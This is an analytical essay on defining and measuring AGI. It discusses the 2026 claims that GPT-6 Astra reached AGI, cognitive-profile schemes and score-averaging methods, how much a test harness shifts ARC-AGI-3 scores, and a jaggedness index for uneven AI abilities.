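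So the measure can't show whether Astra is more intelligent than a lawyer. *From AGI to ASI* uses it to support the view that intelligence lies on a continuum, with no natural stopping point at the human level. But the measure supports this view only for intelligence averaged over all computable worlds, and critics can reasonably ask why that average should matter to people, who live in only one of them.

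### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, referring to AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). He left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he once expected AGI to arrive in a single recognisable moment, but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces.

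Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, writing on X that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) says that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. But The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter. He came closest to his own definition in the Stratechery interview, where he described a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whatever the mechanism.

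Huang had made the same claim in March, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* At that time he did define AGI, as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could do this in theory, but that it remains hypothetical until someone builds such a company with AI alone or with one person in charge.

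The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, since Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, The Next Web reports, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The incentive doesn't make Huang wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on his word.

AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra against proposed tests for AGI. It found evidence for several components of general intelligence, but no direct tests of Astra on others. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain.

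The comparison also shows why it is a mistake to combine the achievements of several systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then wrote it in a form that a computer could check. The discovery shows what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself.

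Most of Astra's published scores are hard to place on the Levels of AGI grid because they are shares of questions or tasks, not percentiles of people. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The OSWorld 2.0 score could be above or below that of the median skilled computer user. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, which Astra beat, but the test covers only one kind of task.

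Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up for a bet. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. By Roytburg's account, the list turns what a well-educated adult can do into concrete tasks, such as laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The screenplay doesn't fit that description, since hardly any educated adults could write one. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI has "absolutely" not met the educated-adult standard. His example was GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists between music services. Because the example involved GPT-5.6, it is weak evidence about Astra.

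Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the other side. The consultancy accuses critics like Marcus of moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence, and judges Astra by criteria it published in August 2025. Astra meets the criterion for building tools, because it wrote its own software libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games. It barely meets the one for teaching itself, since what it learned disappeared when the run ended, and Forrester finds it weak at collaboration. But the first of Forrester's four stages only requires a system to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is an odd thing to call general and a much lower standard than Competent AGI.

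Marcus and Forrester both set out their criteria before Astra appeared, so neither chose them to fit the result. They reach opposite conclusions because they set different thresholds.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Levels of AGI) | Yes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| First stage of AGI (Forrester) | Barely, in Forrester's judgement |
| Competent AGI (Levels of AGI) | Possibly, but most of its scores can't show it |
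| Creating a billion-dollar company (Huang, March 2026) | Not yet shown |
| Eight of ten difficult tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not shown |
| ASI (*From AGI to ASI*) | No |

The claim that AGI has arrived is therefore true if AGI means level 1, but AI had already reached that level three years earlier. Nobody has shown that AI has reached level 2. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg called the September declarations premature and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

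A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, comes closer to some definitions of AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls it "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That standard is well above the median human's ability, but it leaves out much of what people do at work.

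Mollick's evidence is a set of informal trials. Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard into a games console with six games on its first attempt, without public instructions. It also wrote a study of how fees affect the number of new companies, which Mollick thought was close to a real research contribution but not publishable as it stood. The study was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for a website about a famously difficult literature course, the first version was accurate and joyless. The model could fix such problems within minutes, but it didn't identify them by itself. Recognising the limits of one's own work is one of the metacognitive skills that Morris and colleagues consider essential to generality.

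By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car everywhere, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reply pointing out that the 17-year-old also had 17 years of earlier training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying customers.

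Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so on that one problem a mathematician and an AI together did what a large community of experts hadn't managed in far more than ten years. But the definition in *From AGI to ASI* requires such performance across virtually all areas of human activity, which would include driving. The Levels of AGI grid leaves out physical tasks, so LeCun's example doesn't count against an ASI under that grid. Failing at a mental task, such as cutting a 182-page paper down to a readable length, would count against it.

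## Cognitive profiles and how they are scored

A cognitive profile is a capability profile made up mostly of mental abilities. It is more informative than a label such as "Competent AGI", from which an employer can't tell which tasks a system will fail. Anyone who builds a cognitive profile has to decide which abilities to list, how to test them, what to compare the results with, and whether to combine them into a total. Four recent schemes differ greatly in these choices.

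### Ten domains from human psychology

Krakauer points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using what psychologists know about it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities, and it takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

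CHC theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists derived it from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

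Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. They left out physical abilities such as movement and touch.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
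| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
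| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is a sum. Visual processing, for example, gives up to 4 points for perception, 3 for generating images and video, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for scanning a complex scene. GPT-5 earned 2 points for perception, 2 for generation and none for the other two. A third of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

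No domain can contribute more than 10 points, so exceptional mathematics scores no higher than a well-educated adult's. The effect is clearest in the speed score. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, but each of these skills is worth only one point, and it scored zero on the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

The zero for memory storage is the most striking result. GPT-5 could handle a long document within one session, but it couldn't learn from the session and use the lesson a week later. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought this was the only gap that would need a breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering could probably close the rest. GPT-5 also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, but they note that Anthropic's models invented facts far less often. GPT-5's profile therefore didn't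 represent AI in general, even in 2025.

The scheme takes its list of domains from an existing theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, points out that this prevents a company from passing by choosing the domains where its system excels. But it also finds the scheme's definition unclear about whether a system may rely on prompting by a person to show what it can do.

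Anyone can apply the scheme, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let graders use the best tests available. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders could reasonably score the same system differently. The human standard is also imprecise. A score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, and many graduates would presumably score lower.

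These scores are out of date, and nobody seems to have published newer ones. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, also took its AI scores from the original table. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would almost certainly score higher than GPT-5, but it is unclear by how much, especially on memory storage.

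### Ten faculties and a human distribution

Google DeepMind's framework deals with the loose human standard by testing people too. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list eight basic faculties:

- Perception, which covers sight, hearing and the reading of text.
- Generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions.
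- Attention, or focusing on what matters.
- Learning, or acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory, or keeping information over time.
- Reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Mathematics isn't counted as a faculty. Speed isn't either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to report speed separately for every faculty.

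To build a profile, testers give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a task's structure can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

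Burnell and colleagues describe three types of profile. A system below the human median on at least one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. Burnell and colleagues considered using the best score in the sample instead of the 99th percentile, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

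The middle type is rarer among people than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but still below half.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated these types with invented systems. They judged existing tests inadequate for measuring real systems, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics on new private tests. No measured profile covering all ten faculties appears to have followed by December 2026.

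Researchers have made this kind of comparison for single abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gave people and language models the same five creative tasks, such as finding unusual uses for an object and writing a short story. It compared 201 people with 80 model evaluations after removing off-task answers and adjusting the scores for answer length. It measured novelty and diversity, which are only part of creativity. Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list because judgements of creative quality are so subjective, but they included some of the processes behind it.

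### Levels described in words

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, relies on expert judgement more than on scores. Its experts wrote a five-level scale for each of nine domains, two of which involve robots. Level 5 usually describes full or nearly full human ability. For manipulation, level 1 is picking up simple objects in a tidy setting, level 3 includes setting a table, and level 5 includes helping a person dress.

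| Domain | Level of current AI, according to the OECD |
|---|---|
| Language | About 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 3 for understanding everyday language, nearer 1 for the kinds of problems handled |
| Creativity | Up to 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

The descriptions are easy for a government or school to use, and they cover physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. But they are hard to treat as one profile because the language rating describes systems like ChatGPT, while the manipulation rating describes factory robots, and no single machine has this set of abilities. There is also no reason to think that level 3 in language is as hard to reach as level 3 in vision.

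The type of evidence also varies. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and also rated 32 component abilities, and both methods suggested level 3 as the highest reliable level. For memory, they examined the design of systems instead of testing them. For creativity, they had no comprehensive benchmark, and two of their claims are hard to reconcile. They credit recent models with surprising outputs, which level 3 requires, but also say that most generative systems struggle to produce them.

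A single level can hide uneven abilities within a domain. ChatGPT and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity, but is worse at solving social problems.

The OECD published these indicators as a test version and based many ratings on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The problem-solving rating in particular is badly out of date, because AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. The robot ratings may still be more accurate, but that would need checking.

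### Rating what each question demands

An average score doesn't show which questions a system will get wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A user can't tell from that figure whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if the problem is known to be very easy or very hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by rating the questions as well as the systems.

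Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, where a question makes no demand of that kind, to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how much work a question contains (volume) and how unusual it is (atypicality). In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

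A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 test questions, giving almost 290,000 ratings in all. Zhou and colleagues checked that these ratings agreed with people's. They then tested 15 language models and plotted how each model's success rate changed as a demand increased. Each curve gives one ability score, on the same scale as the demands.

In a simple case, systems and questions are scored on the same four abilities. A system with scores (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question requires level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. Its level 4 in the third ability doesn't make up for this. Comparing scores with demands both predicts the failure and explains it, and the same method could help match systems to jobs.

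To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate the chance of success from the demand ratings. It did better than programs that worked directly from a question's text, especially on types of task that were not in its training data.

The scales for volume and atypicality help separate ability from other causes of success and failure. Suppose an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such exercises, though none of the sums is hard. Atypicality matters because a model may succeed on a common question by having memorised the answer. Zhou and colleagues also rated how hard each question was to guess, since lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can make a system look better than it is.

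Many benchmarks tested something other than what their designers intended, or did not cover the full range of difficulty. The profiles also showed that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length raised scores for logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding people.

Unlike percentiles, these scores don't depend on who else took the test, and the scales have no upper limit, so they can still measure models as they improve. But a score of level 4 in logical reasoning doesn't show how many people could do the same, so comparing a system with people requires a separate study of people. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to pick smaller sets of test questions to make evaluations cheaper.

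### How much should a weakness count?

Many readers want one number, and the way to calculate it matters a great deal when a profile is uneven. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%.

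The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, gives low scores even more weight. The strictest measure is the profile's floor, the system's level on its weakest skill. The table shows how the four measures change as the tenth score rises.

| Tenth score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
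| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean but warned that a high total can hide a serious weakness. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but could not store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They therefore recommended publishing the whole profile with the total.

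Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the total. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, poor working memory limits reasoning. The replacement uses a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

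| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure given earlier.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since it scored zero on memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which keeps the formulas from breaking down. Replacing each zero with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to justify one substitute over the other.

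The score is also very sensitive to improvements in the weakest domain. Fourati considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its coherence score would be about 55%. Such a large increase might be right if memory was holding everything else back, but the formula is built on that assumption and can't be used to test it.

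Fourati supports the measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability measure different things, and GPT-5 scored far higher on many other tests.

Dividing the domains more finely creates another problem. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for hearing came from transcribing speech and from its synthetic voice. It scored zero for distinguishing speech sounds, for rhythm and for music. A geometric mean of those five parts is close to zero, which Fourati takes as a sign that even 24% is too generous. But if testers keep dividing abilities into smaller ones, they will eventually find a zero in almost any profile, including most people's. Because zeros lower a geometric mean so much, using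 one requires a good argument for where to stop dividing.

How much a strength in one ability should make up for a weakness in another depends on the work. A zero for memory storage hardly matters if an assistant only summarises one contract, but an assistant that follows a lawsuit for a year needs to remember it, and excellent mathematics won't help. No single average can describe both cases. Fourati also accepts that one number isn't enough, and recommends reporting the ordinary average and the coherence score together. The coherence score still mixes how able a system is with how uneven it is, which a separate index of jaggedness is meant to avoid.

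### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory describes how abilities vary together among people. Machines needn't vary in the same way, so the ten domains may be poor categories for them. Zhou and colleagues, for example, consider working memory and processing speed meaningful for people but not very informative about AI. Burnell and colleagues avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term systems because that division reflects how human brains work. They would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, whatever mechanism it uses.

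Some machine abilities have no human counterpart. People read text through their eyes or fingertips, but a language model receives it directly as encoded pieces of words. Burnell and colleagues require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page, though they concede that skipping the visual step makes this easier. They expect to add new categories as AI systems develop other abilities that people lack.

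Researchers who accept the ten CHC-based domains can still group them differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces them to two groups, roughly knowledge and fluid thinking, and leaves out vision and hearing. The knowledge group includes both kinds of long-term memory, so a simple average over it would give GPT-5 66% and hide its score of zero for long-term memory storage.

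A test can also measure the wrong ability. Khoja and Hiscott report that AI models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes. When the models received the same problems described in words, the best of them gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people. Their reasoning was apparently good enough, but they couldn't see the patterns properly. A profile based only on the picture version would therefore score their reasoning too low.

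Human categories are still useful for describing AI systems, because people set most of the tasks these systems do, and "it can't remember last week" is easier to act on than an unnamed statistical factor. But a human category is only a reasonable starting guess about a machine, and researchers should check whether it predicts anything about how the machine performs.

### Does a profile predict real work?

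Burnell and colleagues think each faculty matters in practice. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding will probably handle difficult conversations badly. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say their total score doesn't directly predict automation.

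Zhou and colleagues have the best evidence that performance can be predicted, but they predict success on test questions, which have fixed wording and answers that someone can mark. A job often takes weeks and includes deciding which questions to ask.

Another reason for caution is Zhu's finding, described earlier, that several factors predicted work-related scores only slightly better than one overall average did. Profiles might predict better with broader tests, since the benchmarks in that study barely tested memory across sessions, hearing or handling objects. Until someone tests this, a profile is more useful for finding a system's likely weak points than for estimating how well it will do a job.

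### One model, two scores

Tools and settings can change a profile as much as a new model does. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of past work, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. They argue that these workarounds make systems look more general than they are, and that rereading takes too much computation and becomes too unreliable for work that builds up over weeks.

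Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and people use the parts together. Testing the parts separately is also defensible, because a researcher deciding what to improve should look for weaknesses that the tools hide. A customer mostly wants to know whether the tools make up for those weaknesses.

The ARC-AGI-3 games show how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, did so badly on them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the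 record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which is known as compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but these were general settings that it already used in its products.

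That distinction matters to ARC Prize, which runs the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes experiments in which a harness with hand-written strategies let a model solve games the harness's designers had seen, but did not help it with unfamiliar games. A high score obtained this way would mostly measure the designers' intelligence.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with both its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and one that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. It also varied how much Astra was set to reason.

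| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored almost perfectly at every setting. Without preserved reasoning, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and its best run with the standard harness cost more, about $26,000 compared with $19,000.

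OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and calls the test saturated. ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher figure shows what Astra can do with features OpenAI designed for it.

If capability means what a system can do when properly equipped, 99.9% is the better measure of Astra's capability at these games. It is also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move. The same argument doesn't extend to a third harness that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra could write and run its own code, because the human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

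OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Together, people solved every game, but few individuals were that successful or efficient. Astra's best score was above 48% with either harness, although ARC Prize measured it on a different, semi-private set of games. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Astra beats the average tester, but it plays almost perfectly only when its reasoning is preserved.

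The result would change much less in a full profile. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-style puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, where a perfect score would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%. Preserving a model's reasoning during a game wouldn't earn points for long-term storage unless the model could carry what it had learned into a later session and use it.

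## Uneven ability: measuring jaggedness and explaining it

AI researchers use the word "jagged" for a profile like GPT-5's, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. The word entered the field in September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reported an experiment on management consultants. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks beyond its ability, although the two can seem equally difficult. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, explains in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for strengths and weaknesses that didn't match people's intuitions about difficulty. A journal published the paper only in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), and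 by then the word was in common use.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. He gave the example that leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, reports that Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy admitted he might have come across it.

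"Jagged frontier" describes a boundary between tasks, while "jagged intelligence" describes a system, which Karpathy contrasted with people. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* quotes his view that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses "jagged" in a third sense, for a model that answers one question correctly and then gets a very similar one wrong with equal confidence. It can be accurate on average and still hard to use, because nobody can tell which answers to trust. A system could have this problem even if its average score were the same in every skill.

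### Departure from the human pattern

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of jaggedness. Its first author, Meredith Ringel Morris, also led the work on the Levels of AGI. Nobody is equally good at everything, and even the average of a large group of people has peaks and valleys. The paper therefore calls a system smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones, and jagged only to the extent that they differ. Most people recognise faces well and multiply large numbers badly, so a machine with the same pattern would be smooth.

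To measure jaggedness, they first compare the system with people on each task:

*z*ᵢ′ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)).

Here *x*ᵢ is the system's score on task *i*, *μ*ᵢ is the human average and *σ*ᵢ is the human standard deviation. The fraction is the same measure as in the bookkeeping example, the number of standard deviations between the system's score and the human average. The rest of the formula caps it at *C*, so if *C* is 3, a value of 40 counts as 3. Without the cap, one enormous value, such as a calculator's at arithmetic, would outweigh all the others.

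The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores:

*J* = √((1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ′ − *z̄*′)²),

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄*′ is the average clipped score. *J* is zero if the system is equally far from the human average on every task, whether it is better or worse than people. The highest possible value is *C*.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

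| Model | AIME score | *z*′ | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z*′ | Average *z*′ | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two clipped scores. The newer model improved on both tests, but much more on the visual puzzles, so the gap shrank from about 3.0 to 1.8 and *J* fell by 0.6. Reporting the average alongside *J* separates the rise in ability from the fall in unevenness.

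### Testing the index

Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the example only to show the method. But even with more tasks, the result depends on which ones are chosen. If Gemini 3 Pro took a third test and scored at the cap of 3, its *J* would rise from 0.91 to about 1.07. If both models scored −1 on the third test instead, *J* would be 1.41 for the older model and 1.35 for the newer one, and most of the improvement would disappear.

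There is no obvious list of tasks to use. Morris and colleagues consider cognitive abilities, which give a manageable ten to twenty categories but may not predict useful work. They also consider practical skills. One official American list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A third option is to weight tasks by what people use AI for, but that changes as AI changes.

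The choice of people for comparison matters as much as the choice of tasks. The human average on AIME comes from contestants who qualified by doing well in an earlier contest, while the average on the visual puzzles comes from a more ordinary sample. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 3 Pro would probably reach the cap in mathematics, which would raise its *J* from 0.91 to 1.26.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. A system with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have a *J* of 0.47, although neither test would show any weakness.

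The cap causes the opposite error. Suppose a system is 4 standard deviations above people at one skill, 10 at another and 50 at a third. The formula turns all three scores into 3, so *J* is zero and the system counts as perfectly smooth. This would hardly have mattered in 2023, but it matters more as AI improves. *J* can fall because a system's weak skills have caught up or because its strong ones have passed the cap, and you can't tell which from *J* alone. Anyone who reports *J* should also report how many scores hit the cap.

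It is also unclear how large *J* must be to count as unusual. *J* is measured against the average of many people, so individuals have a *J* above zero too. If people's scores on the two tests followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have a *J* above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and only about 0.3% would be above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. On those assumptions, the older model's profile was unusual by human standards, while the newer model's was uneven but not unusual.

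### A floor with peaks above it

*J* doesn't show how capable a system is, so Morris and colleagues pair it with the floor of the system's profile. They suggest reading each level of AGI as a floor that the system may exceed in some skills. A Competent AGI would be at least Competent at everything and perhaps superhuman at a few things.

This reading removes the ambiguity in the Levels of AGI grid about how many tasks count as "most". The earlier example of a system at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks and the 20th on the other 40 would be an Emerging AGI. But a strict floor is very harsh. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would put it below even Emerging, ChatGPT's level on the grid two years before. The floor, like the geometric mean, also depends on how finely testers divide the skills.

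Morris and colleagues think a model with an Emerging floor is unlikely to affect society much, even if it has great strengths, because most uses need at least some memory and planning. But they also think a highly jagged system could transform society long before its floor reaches human level across all skills. Both can be true if some floor between those levels is high enough. They suggest that Competent might be, but leave the question open. Great strength in one field seems to be able to matter a great deal within that field even before the floor is that high. In late 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while leading models still had obvious gaps elsewhere.

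### Why machines are uneven

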